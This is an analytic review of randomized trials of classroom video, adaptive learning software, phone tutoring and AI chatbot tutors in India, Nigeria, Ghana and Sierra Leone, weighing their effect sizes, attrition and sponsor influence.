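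In the Indian state of Haryana, teachers did use the technology, and pupils learned less. In *Explaining the Productivity Paradox*, de Barros (2022) divided 240 government secondary schools by lottery into three equal groups and tested 24,584 pupils in grades 9 and 10. The first group got television sets and tablets with 1,127 short Hindi videos that followed the curriculum, along with workbooks, two days of training and regular visits from coaches. The second got only the workbooks, training and coaching, and the third carried on as before. Pupils did not handle the devices, and the number of lessons, the teachers and the syllabus stayed the same, so the videos could only help or hinder the existing teaching.

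By November 2019, pupils in the video schools were 0.16 SD behind the third group in maths and level with it in science. Strong and weak pupils were affected alike. Observers rated the quality of teaching 0.46 SD lower, and pupils enjoyed the subjects less and found them harder. Both groups that got the programme spent 6 to 7 percentage points less of their class time on instruction. The workbook group's maths scores fell between those of the other two groups and were not statistically distinguishable from either. Because the workbook group lost instruction time too, the disruption cannot all be due to the screens.

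De Barros suggests that the loss came from a period of adjustment, in which teachers who change how they work get worse before they get better. If so, a trial of a few months measures only the decline. The Peruvian data show no recovery over eight years, but that is weak evidence against his explanation, since teachers in Peru had hardly changed how they taught.

Beg and colleagues ran a smaller pilot of a similar programme in Pakistan and got the opposite result. De Barros reports that eighth-graders there gained 0.2 to 0.3 SD in maths and science. Both programmes trained teachers, but only the Pakistani one included extra tutoring at home, so the videos and training may not explain the whole gain.

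### Why the programmes failed

Ferman and colleagues draw on five reviews published between 2016 and 2020, including one by Rodriguez-Segura, that fairly consistently distinguish the effects of devices from those of teaching software. In their summary, handing out hardware in developing countries does not raise scores. Software that helps pupils practise does better, especially when it adjusts to each child's level, as the Indian program Mindspark does. However, most of the good evidence for practice software comes from programmes that also gave pupils extra hours of study.

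More recent assessments have mostly confirmed this. Cueto and colleagues still concluded in 2026 that gains often come from after-school programmes with guided learning, and that researchers know much less about how to make technology work in ordinary lessons. Their decade of records also makes it harder to argue that laptops just need more time. De Barros lists trials in which textbooks, flipcharts, school grants and higher teacher pay also failed to raise scores when schools got little else.

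The trials support six explanations for failure, some much better than others.

1. Schools got devices without a way of teaching with them. This is the best established, because two randomized trials in Peru, with 849 schools between them, found no gain in test scores, and the second ruled out all but very small ones. They tested a laptop without a teaching program, though, so the result does not carry over directly to an AI tutor.

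2. Software replaced sound lessons. The Gujarat trial shows that this can do real damage, but the figure of 0.57 SD rests on 23 schools run by one charity. Brazil suggests that swapping one lesson a week for a good program is closer to neutral. There is supporting evidence from China, where a program raised scores when a charity ran it as an extra and had no effect when a government agency ran it. The researchers there think officials had used it in place of lessons. The harm should be smaller where the lessons are worse, and none of these trials tested that.

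3. The exercises were too hard. de Barros and Ganimian (2023), in *Which Students Benefit from Computer-Based Individualized Instruction?*, tested this directly with 1,528 pupils in 15 schools in Rajasthan, all of whom used the same software. Some could open only the exercises for their grade, while others got exercises at their own level. After nine months the second arrangement had raised the weakest quarter of each class by 0.22 SD, but the benefit did not extend to the average pupil. That is good evidence from a small number of unusually favoured schools. It doesn't explain every failure, since Khan Academy adjusts its exercises and still produced no gain in Brazil.

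4. Pupils hardly used the software for learning. Surveys and usage records document this well in Peru, Colombia and Brazil, and Khan Academy has run into it again with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. But none of these trials assigned pupils to more or fewer hours by lottery, so how much more they would have learned with heavier use is a guess. Haryana shows that teachers can take a programme up properly and still get worse results.

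5. Teachers had no real part in it. The evidence here is mixed. The Gyan Shala software left the teacher with little to do but switch on the power, and pupils who used it after hours probably still gained. Pakistan's success came with trained teachers, while Colombia and Haryana trained theirs and got nothing or worse. Training alone is clearly not enough. Whether teachers' involvement is necessary remains open.

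6. Nobody kept the equipment working. This is the weakest of the six as an explanation of the results, however real the problem is for a ministry. Laptops in Peru began to break or go missing in noticeable numbers only in 2014, after five years without any gain. About half of the Brazilian schools had technical trouble at some point, mostly with the internet connection, yet these faults made no separate difference to scores, perhaps because a teacher whose connection failed could go back to an ordinary lesson.

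## Trials of adaptive software and phone tutoring that worked

Software similar to Khan Academy did far better in several Indian trials than Khan Academy had done in Brazil. One of the Indian trials produced some of the largest gains measured in government middle schools. The Indian trials differed from the unsuccessful ones mainly in how long pupils used the software, what it replaced, and whether someone was there to keep the sessions going.

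### How adaptive software works

Adaptive learning software draws on a bank of questions and explanations that its makers wrote in advance. Each pupil goes through a cycle:

1. The program gives a diagnostic test, choosing easier or harder questions according to the answers so far, until it has an estimate of the pupil's level.
2. It places her at that level, whatever grade she is enrolled in.
3. She works through explanations and exercises that get harder as she succeeds.
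4. When she goes wrong, the program uses the mistake to decide what comes next.
5. It tests her again and moves her on once she has mastered the topic.

The fourth step needs the most careful design. Suppose a pupil has to add 27 and 15. If she answers 32, she has probably forgotten to carry the ten, and a reminder and a few more sums may be enough. If she answers 312, she has added each column and written the two results side by side, which suggests that she does not understand place value and needs to go back further. *Personalised Adaptive Learning (PAL)* (2026), a brochure by PAL Works, which promotes such software in India, gives a similar example in which the program goes back to grouping numbers into tens and ones, then reintroduces carrying in small steps.

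Developers of adaptive software have to choose how far back to send a pupil who is struggling. Too little review leaves the gap unfilled, and too much can keep the pupil on easy work. Researchers in Andhra Pradesh, India, tested this by randomly assigning pupils in the same schools to two versions of the software. When a pupil failed a problem, one version went back at most one grade, while the other went back three or four. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register their trials, preliminary results favour the version that went back further. Its users scored about one percentage point higher, equal to 0.2 standard deviations. The questions came from the software itself, though, so the result may not carry over to an independent test.

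A pupil can't ask adaptive software her own questions, as she can with an AI tutor. But she also doesn't have to judge whether its explanations are right, a burden Dang and Nguyen describe, because the makers can check every explanation before she sees it.

The case for adaptive teaching rests on how much pupils in the same class differ. In *Adapting for scale*, Muralidharan and Singh (2025) measured this in government schools in the state of Rajasthan, using the diagnostic test in Mindspark, an adaptive program made by the Indian company Educational Initiatives. The average eighth-grader was at fourth-grade level in maths, with individuals ranging from second- to eighth-grade level. In Hindi, the average eighth-grader was two grades behind. About 79% of the variation in eighth-graders' maths levels and 89% of the variation in their Hindi levels was within classes.

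These gaps start early and grow, because pupils' maths skills advance at about half the speed of the textbooks. Under Indian law, children also moved up a grade each year whether or not they had learned the material. So a teacher who follows the eighth-grade textbook is teaching lessons four years ahead of the average pupil.

### Mindspark in Delhi

The first trial of Mindspark took place in after-school centres in Delhi, with 619 pupils in grades 6 to 9 who had expressed interest in the program. A lottery gave 314 of them a place. *Disrupting Education?* (Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian, 2019) reports intent-to-treat effects of 0.37 SD in maths and 0.23 SD in Hindi after four and a half months. For a pupil who attended for 90 days, the estimated effects are 0.6 SD in maths, the figure quoted in the World Bank blog post, and 0.39 SD in Hindi.

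A gain of 0.37 SD equals the average for human tutoring in the trials that Nickow and colleagues pooled. But the pupils were volunteers, the centres existed only to deliver Mindspark, and the sessions came on top of school. The trial therefore could not separate the effect of the software from the effect of more study. It also provided little evidence about how the program would work if a government put it into ordinary schools, where whole classes would use it and it would take time from other activities.

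### Mindspark in Rajasthan's schools

Muralidharan and Singh, Educational Initiatives and the state government of Rajasthan then redesigned the programme to run during the school day. They chose 80 government schools with room for a computer lab. These schools run from grade 1 to grade 12 and are better equipped than ordinary primary schools. A lottery picked one school from each pair of similar schools, so 40 schools and about 6,500 pupils got the programme.

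Each programme school received laptops, spare batteries for power cuts, and a lab assistant, hired locally for about $150 a month, who kept the machines running and helped pupils log in but did no teaching. Each class had six lab periods a week of 35 to 40 minutes, three for maths and three for Hindi. Teachers were supposed to attend, answer questions and keep order. Where there were too few laptops, two pupils of the same sex and similar level shared one, and weaker pupils got priority for a machine of their own.

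After 18 months, pupils in the programme schools were 0.22 SD ahead of those in the comparison schools in maths and 0.20 SD ahead in Hindi. Pupils in the comparison schools gained 0.47 SD in maths and 0.31 SD in Hindi over the same period, so the software increased normal progress by about half in maths and about two-thirds in Hindi. The researchers wrote the tests independently of Mindspark, with oral questions for the youngest children and a range wide enough to measure progress far below grade level.

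Part of this might be extra time, because schools took some periods from other subjects to make up for the lessons they had lost. The increase was largest in the middle grades:

| | Extra scheduled time in maths and Hindi | Added gain in maths | As a share of normal progress | Added gain in Hindi | As a share of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grades 1–5 | 6.5% | 0.15 SD | 22% | 0.20 SD | 53% |
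| Grades 6–8 | 25% | 0.25 SD | 100% | 0.15 SD | 65% |

In every case the share of added learning is well above the share of added time. When Muralidharan and Singh looked only at grades that spent the same total time on maths and Hindi, including the lab, as the paired comparison school, they found almost the same gains. So these pupils probably learned more from a Mindspark period than from the lesson it replaced. Pupils' scores in English, science and social studies were slightly lower than in comparison schools, but the differences were too small to distinguish from zero.

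This result is the opposite of Gujarat's and better than Brazil's. Dosage is one likely reason, since Rajasthan scheduled 105 to 120 minutes of maths software a week, while Brazil scheduled a single 50-minute period. Gujarat's drill exercises also replaced good scripted teaching, whereas Mindspark worked at each pupil's level and replaced lessons pitched years above most of the class. No randomised trial varied these features one at a time, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement.

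### Equal gains and unequal progress

Stronger and weaker pupils gained about the same amount from Mindspark in Rajasthan. Muralidharan and Singh divided each grade into fifths by starting score and found no reliable difference in gains between the fifths, except that weaker pupils seemed to gain somewhat more in Hindi. They also found no difference in gains between boys and girls or between pupils from richer and poorer families. Weak pupils improved most on easy questions, while in maths the strongest pupils improved most on hard ones, as one would expect if the program was adapting to each pupil's level.

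In the comparison schools, pupils with higher starting scores learned more over the next 18 months, so the same added gain is a bigger proportional improvement for a weak pupil. For example, if a weak pupil would normally gain 0.20 SD in 18 months and a strong one 0.60 SD, software that adds 0.20 SD to each doubles the weak pupil's progress and increases the strong pupil's by a third. These numbers are only an illustration, since the trial's data do not allow an exact figure for the weakest group. The Delhi trial found the same pattern.

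In this example the strong pupil pulls ahead by 0.40 SD with or without the software. Adaptive software helps weak pupils most in proportional terms, but it leaves the gap within a class about where it would have been anyway. The levelling theory predicts that the gap would narrow, while Ceci and Papierno would expect a programme open to all to widen it. The result probably depends on the timetable, which sent everyone in the class to the lab for the same number of periods, so access and uptake hardly differed between strong and weak pupils.

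The gap between these pupils and the official curriculum shrank. On Mindspark's own diagnostic test, pupils advanced 1.7 grade levels in maths and 2.1 in Hindi over the 18 months, roughly a grade for each year of school. This measure has no comparison group and covers only pupils who took both tests. If these gains are accurate, children who started the program in first grade might never fall four years behind, but the trial was too short to test that. An 18-month pandemic school closure made the planned long-term follow-up hard to interpret.

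These gains did not show up in the standardized exams that Rajasthan sets in grades 5 and 8. Muralidharan and Singh found no significant effect in maths or Hindi, and if anything, scores in the programme schools were slightly lower. The reason is in the usage records, which show that more than 97% of the about 3.7 million maths questions Mindspark gave eighth-graders in the second year were below eighth-grade level. A pupil who moves from second- to fourth-grade arithmetic has learned something useful but will still fail an eighth-grade exam.

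In Delhi, the top third of pupils did better on school exams, probably because their exercises were closer to grade level, but pupils in the Rajasthan trial did not. Nearly all the Rajasthan teachers found Mindspark useful, though for understanding rather than for exams. The researchers had excluded grades 9 and 10 because the exams in those grades have serious consequences for pupils. For a poor family whose child needs a certificate to get a job or a college place, the lack of any exam gain is a real limitation. Still, pupils did not do measurably worse despite losing between a quarter and a half of their grade-level teaching in the two subjects, so the null result may be better than it looks.

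### The adult in the computer room

The lab assistant was the largest running cost, so in the third year the programme gave each assistant three or four schools instead of one. Use of Mindspark immediately fell to about half the previous year's level. Because Mindspark logs every session, managers noticed quickly and worked with the schools, and use recovered by November 2019. Over the whole year, use was about 15% lower than the year before.

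Learning gains also fell. Muralidharan and Singh estimate that the software added 0.10 SD in maths that year, down from 0.14 SD the year before, and 0.07 SD in Hindi, down from 0.12 SD. These estimates do not come from the lottery alone, and the declines are within the margin of error. The relation between time on the software and learning did not weaken, so the most likely explanation is that pupils used it less. Observers found teachers in the lab only about half the time, so the assistants had probably been doing more than looking after laptops.

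The third year also showed how gains fade. After 30 months, pupils in the programme schools were 0.24 SD ahead in maths, barely more than the 0.22 SD after 18 months. Pupils seem to keep only 60 to 70% of such an advantage from one year to the next, and 65% of 0.22 SD plus 0.10 SD is 0.24 SD. A ministry that multiplied one year's effect by the eight years a child spends in these grades would therefore overstate the total gain.

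A later trial in the northern state of Uttar Pradesh tested whether having someone in charge of the computer lab would help pupils learn with Khan Academy, which had produced no gains in Brazil. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* (Oreopoulos, Keyes-Krysakowski and Agarwal, 2026) reports the results from 83 government boarding schools. Adding a lab supervisor raised use from 7.2 to 47.4 minutes a week, and maths scores rose by almost half a standard deviation. According to J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, teachers in schools without a supervisor kept dropping the sessions in favour of other demands.

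This is the closest any of these trials comes to assigning hours of use by lottery, and it strengthens the case that low use explains many failures. The extra minutes may not account for the whole effect, because lab staff may also have encouraged pupils or helped them with the maths. Boarding schools have their pupils all day, which makes sessions easier to schedule than in an ordinary school.

The adult supervising learning software may not need to be a good teacher. *The Relative Effectiveness of Teachers and Learning Software* (2022), by Konstantin Büchel and colleagues, describes a trial in primary schools in El Salvador, where many teachers are poorly qualified. Some classes got extra maths lessons from a teacher, some got extra lessons using software with a technical supervisor, and some got the software with a teacher. All three groups had the same number of extra lessons, so the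 comparison is fairer than in trials where software also adds time. Pupils learned more with software than from a teacher alone, and replacing the supervisor with a teacher added little. This fits the argument that an hour of software helps most where the available teaching is weakest. However, the lessons were all additional, so the trial did not test the effect of cutting ordinary lessons.

### Andhra Pradesh

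Some of the largest reported gains from adaptive software in government schools come from a programme that the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh runs itself. In 2019 the state gave 520 schools 30 tablets each, with maths software from the Indian company ConveGenius, and told teachers in grades 6 to 9 to use it for two of their eight weekly maths periods. Unlike Mindspark, the software follows the state curriculum chapter by chapter. It tests whether pupils know what each chapter requires and offers videos and easier questions to those who do not.

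A team led by Michael Kremer, a Nobel laureate in economics at the University of Chicago, compared 60 schools that had the programme with 60 that did not, covering about 14,000 pupils. According to the UChicago Center in Delhi's *UChicago Study by Michael Kremer Highlights New Insights for EdTech Research* (2025), pupils with the software gained nearly two additional years of learning in about 17 months. The underlying figures, given in the PAL Works brochure, are gains of 0.74 SD for pupils with the software and 0.31 SD for pupils in the comparison schools, a difference of 0.43 SD.

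The arithmetic is correct, since gaining another 0.43 SD at the comparison pupils' pace would take about 24 months. But that pace is slow, and at the 0.3 SD a year that Evans and Yuan calculate for Finland and Texas, the same gain would take a little over 1.4 years. The 0.43 SD is the figure to compare with other trials, and it is about twice the Rajasthan result in maths.

Some of the 0.43 SD difference may reflect familiarity with tablets, because pupils took the final test on them and the programme schools had been using them for 17 months while the comparison schools had not. The researchers have since tested pupils both on paper and on tablets to find out. According to the AEA RCT Registry, the 60 programme schools were chosen from more than 500 where the state was already running the software. Each school's chance of selection depended on how much it had used the software. If heavier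 users were more likely to be chosen, the 0.43 SD result comes from schools that run the programme unusually well.

EducationWorld, an Indian education magazine, reports that girls gained the equivalent of 2.31 years and boys 1.54, which average out to about 1.9. Girls also used the software more, and heavier users gained more, so the difference may come from hours of use rather than more learning per hour. Muralidharan and Singh found no difference between the sexes in Rajasthan, so one trial is weak evidence that such software generally helps girls more. The brochure states that the lowest performers gained most across the Indian studies, but according to its own summary of the Delhi trial, gains did not vary with initial achievement.

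### Tutoring by phone

All of these programmes need a room of working computers. In low-income countries, less than 15% of households have internet access, but over 70% have a mobile phone. *Building Resilient Education Systems* (Angrist, Ainomugisha and colleagues, 2023) reports randomized trials of whether human tutors could teach arithmetic over ordinary phone calls during pandemic school closures. The trials ran from December 2020 to July 2022 and included more than 16,000 households in India, Kenya, Nepal, the Philippines and Uganda. Most of the children were in grades 3 to 5, but those in Kenya were in grades 1 and 2.

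One group of families received weekly text messages with number problems and encouragement. Another received the texts and a 20-minute call each week for eight weeks. The tutor called a parent or other caregiver, who passed the phone to the child or switched on the speaker. The tutor used a short weekly test to decide what to teach, such as subtraction for a child who could add but not subtract. Adaptive software uses the same cycle of testing and placement, but here a person adapted the lessons.

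The calls raised scores by 0.30 to 0.35 SD on average across the five countries. Texts alone raised them by 0.08 SD, mostly because of a gain in Uganda, and had no effect in Kenya or Nepal. In Uganda, the share of fourth-graders who could divide rose from less than 20% to nearly 50%. In Nepal and the Philippines, a lottery also decided whether charity staff or government teachers made the calls. The teachers did at least as well, raising scores by 0.31 SD compared with 0.26 SD for charity staff. This is encouraging because programmes often lose their effect when a government takes them over.

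The gains were largest among children whose caregivers had no more than primary schooling, which is the clearest sign of a narrowing skill gap in any of these trials. These children probably had the least help with arithmetic at home, so the weekly call replaced little existing help. Children who read badly could also follow the lessons because the tutor spoke. Between 70 and 80% of children took part each week, partly because the tutor rang them and found a convenient time.

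Few teaching programmes have produced gains this large in so little time. The eight 20-minute calls totalled 2 hours and 40 minutes, and given the observed participation rate, the average child got about two hours. A gain of 0.30 SD from two hours is 0.15 SD an hour, ten times the 0.015 SD an hour that already seemed generous for an AI tutor. Two features of the trials help explain this. The tests mainly covered the four operations that the tutors were teaching, and the same amount of learning produces a larger measured gain on a narrow test. Schooling was also disrupted, so children had little other teaching. The effects were largest in Uganda and the Philippines, where school closures lasted longest.

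Angrist and colleagues checked whether the test results were reliable. Children in Kenya got similar scores whether researchers tested them by phone or in person, and the calls did not change how hard children tried on the test. Children who got the calls also improved at fractions, which the tutors had not taught. Innovations for Poverty Action (2023) reports that 3,492 third- and fourth-graders took part in the Philippines, where a typhoon destroyed thousands of classrooms during the study. In the affected areas, the calls still produced a gain of 0.26 SD, but the texts alone did not make up for the damage.

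It is less certain that the calls would work as well with schools open. An earlier pilot in Botswana, also during the pandemic, produced a gain of only 0.12 SD, so results vary a lot even under similar conditions. Muralidharan and Singh doubt that phone tutoring can expand very far, because good tutors are scarce and parents may be less engaged than they were during the closures. A program that could tutor by phone would remove the shortage of tutors, but somebody would still have to get the child to the phone every week.

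## Trials of AI tutors in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone

AI tutors can do much of what the phone tutors did, including asking questions, judging answers and choosing the next step. Trials in Nigeria, Ghana and Sierra Leone gave pupils an AI tutor and had adults get them to the sessions. The reported average gain in each trial was between 0.2 and 0.4 SD, which is large for programmes that took one to three hours a week. How much of each gain came from the AI is less clear, partly because the Nigerian sessions were added to ordinary lessons while those in Sierra Leone mostly replaced them. In Nigeria and Sierra Leone, the pupils who were already ahead gained most.

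### English after school in Nigeria

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) reports a World Bank trial in Benin City, southern Nigeria, in June and July 2024. The team picked nine public secondary schools with computer labs and offered an after-school English course to pupils in their first year of senior secondary school, mostly aged 15. Of these pupils, 52% volunteered. A lottery gave 657 volunteers a place and left 671 with only their ordinary lessons.

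The course had twelve 90-minute sessions, two a week. About 30 pupils attended each session and worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each session covered one topic from that year's English syllabus. Pupils began with a prompt from the teacher that told the chatbot to act as a tutor rather than just supply answers, and then chatted freely. The teachers, who had three days of training, walked round keeping pairs on task but did not teach. Power cuts and internet failures were common, and in the first weeks many pupils had trouble creating an account.

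Pupils with a place scored 0.31 SD higher on the final test, but that test included questions on AI and basic digital concepts, which the comparison pupils had not studied in the sessions. The gain of 0.24 SD on the English questions (0.23 in the paper's abstract) is therefore the fairer figure. On the schools' own end-of-term English exam, the gain was 0.21 SD. This is the most persuasive of the three results, because the schools ran the exam independently and it covered more than the sessions had. The Nigerian sessions followed the syllabus, which may be why they raised exam scores when Mindspark had not. However, pupils sat the exam the day after the last session, so the trial can't show whether the gain lasted.

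The comparison pupils had no after-school sessions, so the trial measured the combined effect of Copilot, up to 18 more hours of English (about 13 at the average attendance of 72%), a computer, a partner and a teacher on hand. It can't show how much of the 0.24 SD gain came from Copilot. If 18 hours of paper exercises on the same topics, under the same teachers, would have raised English scores by 0.15 SD, Copilot added only 0.09 SD, but if the exercises would have done nothing, it added the full 0.24 SD. A third group with the same sessions but no AI could have separated Copilot's effect from that of the extra sessions. The El Salvador trial did something similar by giving every group the same number of extra lessons.

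De Simone and colleagues recommend adding such a group in future, but they doubt that time with teachers explains the gain, since human tutoring does little unless the groups are very small. Their conversion of 0.24 SD into 1.5 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling also supports this doubt, because it implies that a year of school adds only about 0.16 SD. At that rate, 13 more hours of ordinary English lessons would add almost nothing. But the sessions covered the topics that the class was studying at the time, and a test of those topics followed immediately, so the extra time may have added more than ordinary lessons would. Adam and Lester (2026), in *How is AI Disrupting Teachers’ Roles in Low- and Middle-Income Countries?*, leave open whether the gain came from the contact time, access to the technology or the AI tutoring.

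### Missing pupils and one large school

Among pupils with a place, 36% never took the final test, compared with 50% of the comparison group. The main estimate also requires an earlier exam score for each pupil, which leaves 654 of the original 1,328. If the pupils missing from one group differed from those missing from the other, the lottery no longer guarantees a fair comparison.

De Simone and colleagues checked this with Lee bounds, a standard method that assumes the offer of a place kept some pupils in the study who would otherwise have left. They removed that many pupils from the group offered a place, once from the best performers and once from the worst, to get the lowest and highest plausible effects. For the total score, these were 0.26 and 0.33 SD.

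This range is surprisingly narrow. The surplus is about 22% of the tested pupils who had a place, and removing the top 22% of a bell-shaped group lowers its average by nearly 0.4 SD. A simple version of the calculation would therefore give a range from around zero to above 0.6 SD. De Simone and colleagues say they tightened the bounds by accounting for each pupil's school, but a range that depends so much on one adjustment is weak reassurance. In another check, giving more weight to pupils who resembled those who had left reduced the English gain to 0.19 SD and the exam gain to 0.13 SD.

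The result also depends heavily on one school, which supplied 219 of the tested pupils. Without it, the gain in the total score falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD and is only weakly distinguishable from zero. De Simone and colleagues attribute this to the smaller sample, which would make the estimate less certain but would not by itself halve it. For the overall gain to reach 0.31 SD, pupils at that school must have gained about 0.7 SD.

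The volunteers may also not be typical of other pupils. They had scored slightly higher than non-volunteers in the first term and slightly lower in the second, so they were not clearly stronger at English. They may still have been more motivated, which exam scores don't measure.

### Why a full year would probably not add 2 SD

In Nigeria, De Simone and colleagues estimated that each session attended added 0.031 SD. At that rate, the 72 sessions that fit in a 36-week school year would add 2.2 SD. They project 1.2 SD if students miss half of the sessions.

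No pupil attended more than 12 sessions, so the projection assumes that the 72nd session would teach as much as the early ones. De Simone and colleagues looked for diminishing returns and found none, but 12 sessions are too few to reveal them. If the true gain from *n* sessions were 0.031*n* − 0.0003*n*² SD, the second term would subtract only 0.04 SD after 12 sessions, which the trial could not have detected. After 72 sessions it would subtract 1.6 SD, leaving a gain of about 0.7 SD.

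The 2.2 SD estimate is doubtful for other reasons too. It equals about 14 years of ordinary Nigerian schooling by the conversion that De Simone and colleagues use, and it exceeds the two SD that Bloom reported for private tutors. Pupils in Rajasthan kept only 60 to 70% of their advantage from one year to the next, so some of what pupils learned in September would have faded by June. The lottery decided who got a place but not how many sessions each pupil attended, so the gain per session is less certain than the average effect.

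### A WhatsApp tutor in Ghana

Rising Academies, a network of schools in West Africa, developed Rori, a maths tutor that pupils use through WhatsApp, so it works on cheap phones and slow connections. Adam and Lester say it is built on Claude, Anthropic's language model, and can discuss a pupil's goals in maths as well as give practice. The published trial used data from 2023, so its pupils may well have used a simpler version.

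In that trial, Owen Henkel and colleagues gave pupils in grades 3 to 9 a phone for one hour a week to study maths with Rori on their own. Their scores rose by 0.36 SD more than those of pupils without access. The trial covered 11 schools in the Rising Academies network. The researchers assigned access by school, pairing each school that used Rori with a nearby one that did not.

Eleven schools are few for that kind of lottery. Pupils in the same school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so each extra pupil from a school adds less information than a pupil from a new one. *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in poor resource settings* (2024), the AEA RCT Registry entry for a follow-up pilot, reports that about 9% of the variation in scores in the 2023 data lay between groups of pupils rather than within them. If that holds between schools, 90 pupils from one school provide about as much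 information as 10 pupils from 10 different schools. A trial of 11 schools would then have a margin of error of about ±0.35 SD before any adjustment for earlier scores, however many pupils took part. Adjusting can shrink that margin a good deal, but the estimate remains rough.

The developer also tested its own product in its own schools, where staff made frequent monitoring visits. The pilot examined whether Rori works without those visits, but its main purpose was to see how different schools used the phones. J-PAL's *AI, implementation and academic outcomes in low-resource settings* describes a plan for 24 schools, but the registry entry lists 17: eight from Rising Academies, four other low-cost private schools and five government schools. The pilot involved about 2,531 pupils in grades 6 to 9, with lessons from February to May 2025. By the researchers' calculation, it could reliably detect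 only effects of 0.488 SD or more, so it could easily have missed a gain as large as the first trial's.

A planned trial could settle the matter. J-PAL's *Scaling AI-Powered Math Tutoring Across Diverse Educational Contexts* describes a design with 45 schools and about 8,100 pupils, which received support in a September 2025 funding round. J-PAL reports that the pilot showed the programme was feasible but gives no test results from it, and the large trial has none yet.

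### Gemini in maths lessons in Sierra Leone

Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial that avoided the extra lessons and heavy dropout that weakened the Nigerian trial. Fab AI is an organisation that promotes technology for children who learn least. The trial ran from October to December 2025 in 12 government-supported junior secondary schools in Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, with 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older in 48 classes of grades 7 and 8. Within each school and grade, a lottery gave about half the classes Guided Learning, a mode of Google's Gemini chatbot that leads pupils through a problem with questions and hints.

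Teachers used Gemini in two of the four weekly maths periods, or 90 minutes a week, for eight weeks. In each lesson, the teacher introduced the topic, pupils worked on it with Gemini, the class discussed what they had found, and the teacher summed up. Pupils shared devices in pairs, one typing and the other taking notes, and swapped roles each lesson. Teachers prepared the opening prompts themselves. All the maths teachers had taken the same one-day training before the lottery, so the training alone cannot explain a difference between the classes.

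On average, pupils in the Gemini classes finished 0.258 SD ahead after adjustment for earlier scores. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects that fits the data reasonably well, runs from 0.027 to 0.488. The effect was therefore probably positive, but it could be tiny or larger than the average for human tutoring. The Gemini classes had started 0.17 SD behind by chance. Adjusting for earlier scores is normal practice and sensible here, but without it the gain is 0.22 SD and not statistically significant. Comparing how much each group improved gives a gain of 0.32 SD.

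About 69% of pupils in the Gemini classes reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. Google and Fab AI had expected far less, because voluntary use of such tools is often around 5%. The comparison is a little unfair, since these pupils only had to attend a maths lesson. The figure mostly shows that teachers kept to the plan, unlike teachers in Colombia, for example.

Classes used Gemini for about 15 hours on average, and some used it for more than 24. Four maths periods a week for eight weeks add up to only 24 hours, so those classes probably also used it outside the maths timetable. Extra time may therefore explain part of the gain, though much less of it than in Nigeria.

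Google and Fab AI report a treatment-on-the-treated effect of 0.38 SD for pupils who completed the 12 hours. This assumes that pupils who did less gained nothing, even those who did 11 hours. Their other estimate is 0.016 SD per hour of use, or only 0.19 SD for 12 hours. That hourly rate is close to the 0.017 SD that English sessions added in Nigeria, and to the 0.015 SD an hour that seemed generous for an AI tutor before these trials. Short trials that mainly test recent lessons may still overstate what a typical hour adds over a year.

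### How independent the Sierra Leone result is

Google, which sells the product, led the research, and a Google employee led the writing of the report. Google.org, the company's charitable arm, and the Gates Foundation supported the work. Fab AI led the evaluation, and EducAid, a charity that runs schools in Sierra Leone, delivered the programme.

Several safeguards limited how much a sponsor could influence the result. Oxford MeasurEd, an outside consultancy, wrote and ran the tests, and scored them without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Half of the questions covered material taught during the trial, and half covered broader or earlier content. Another firm, Laterite, led the data collection. More than 90% of pupils in each group stayed to the end, a far higher share than in Nigeria.

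The researchers registered their plan in the AEA RCT Registry as *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025) on 18 September 2025, before lessons began, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They changed the entry in January 2026, after the lessons had ended. According to the registry, the number of classes fell from 81 to 48 and the planned number of pupils from about 4,000 to about 2,000. Google and Fab AI explain that only pupils aged 13 or over could use Gemini, so they left out classes with many younger children where schools could not move those children elsewhere. The smallest effect the trial could reliably detect rose from 0.203 to 0.257 SD, almost exactly the size of the gain it found, which is why the interval comes so close to zero.

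Most of the exclusions were in grade 7, which went from 44 classes to 16. The average gain of 0.258 SD describes neither grade well, because grade 7 pupils with Gemini did 0.08 SD worse than those without, while grade 8 pupils gained about 0.35 SD. With so few grade 7 classes, the small loss there may be chance. The difference between the grades is less likely to be, and Google and Fab AI do not explain it.

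Contact between the two groups could also have biased the result in either direction. Many teachers taught both kinds of class, and two said they planned lessons with colleagues from the other group. If good ideas reached the comparison classes, that would shrink the measured effect, and Google and Fab AI argue that spillovers can only work in this direction. But teachers also described comparison pupils pleading to join, and disappointed pupils may try less hard, which would inflate the measured effect.

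Google and Fab AI used another Gemini model to classify all 113,344 messages between pupils and Gemini. About 76% of Gemini's messages posed guiding questions and 2% gave solutions outright. Pupils were mainly after the answer in a quarter of exchanges in the first week, but in 3% by the third week. However, the accounts allowed only Guided Learning, whereas a pupil with an ordinary chatbot at home can ask for the answer and get it. Because pairs shared devices, the researchers could not check whether pupils who had better conversations learned more.

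### Stronger pupils gained more

In Sierra Leone, the effect rose by 0.195 SD for each SD of prior attainment in maths. The interval for this slope runs from 0.074 to 0.315, so the pattern is firmer than the average effect itself. Nigeria shows the same pattern. Reading each result as a straight line gives these gains:

| Gain from the AI tutor, in SD | Nigeria, total score | Sierra Leone, maths |
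|---|---|---|
| Pupil one SD above average beforehand | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Average pupil | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Pupil one SD below average beforehand | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Girls | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| Boys | −0.04 | 0.23 |

The straight line is a simplification, and it is least reliable for the weakest pupils because there are few of them. It implies that Sierra Leonean pupils more than about 1.3 SD below average did worse because of the programme, but it is safer to conclude only that weak pupils gained little.

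De Simone and colleagues write that pupils at every level of earlier performance benefited. They base this on quantile regressions, which compare the two groups at several points in the range of final scores. The lowest scorers among pupils with a place did better than the lowest scorers in the comparison group, but these were not necessarily the pupils who started out weakest, because pupils change rank during a term. The straight-line fit still gives a gain for a pupil one SD below average, but almost none for a pupil two SD below.

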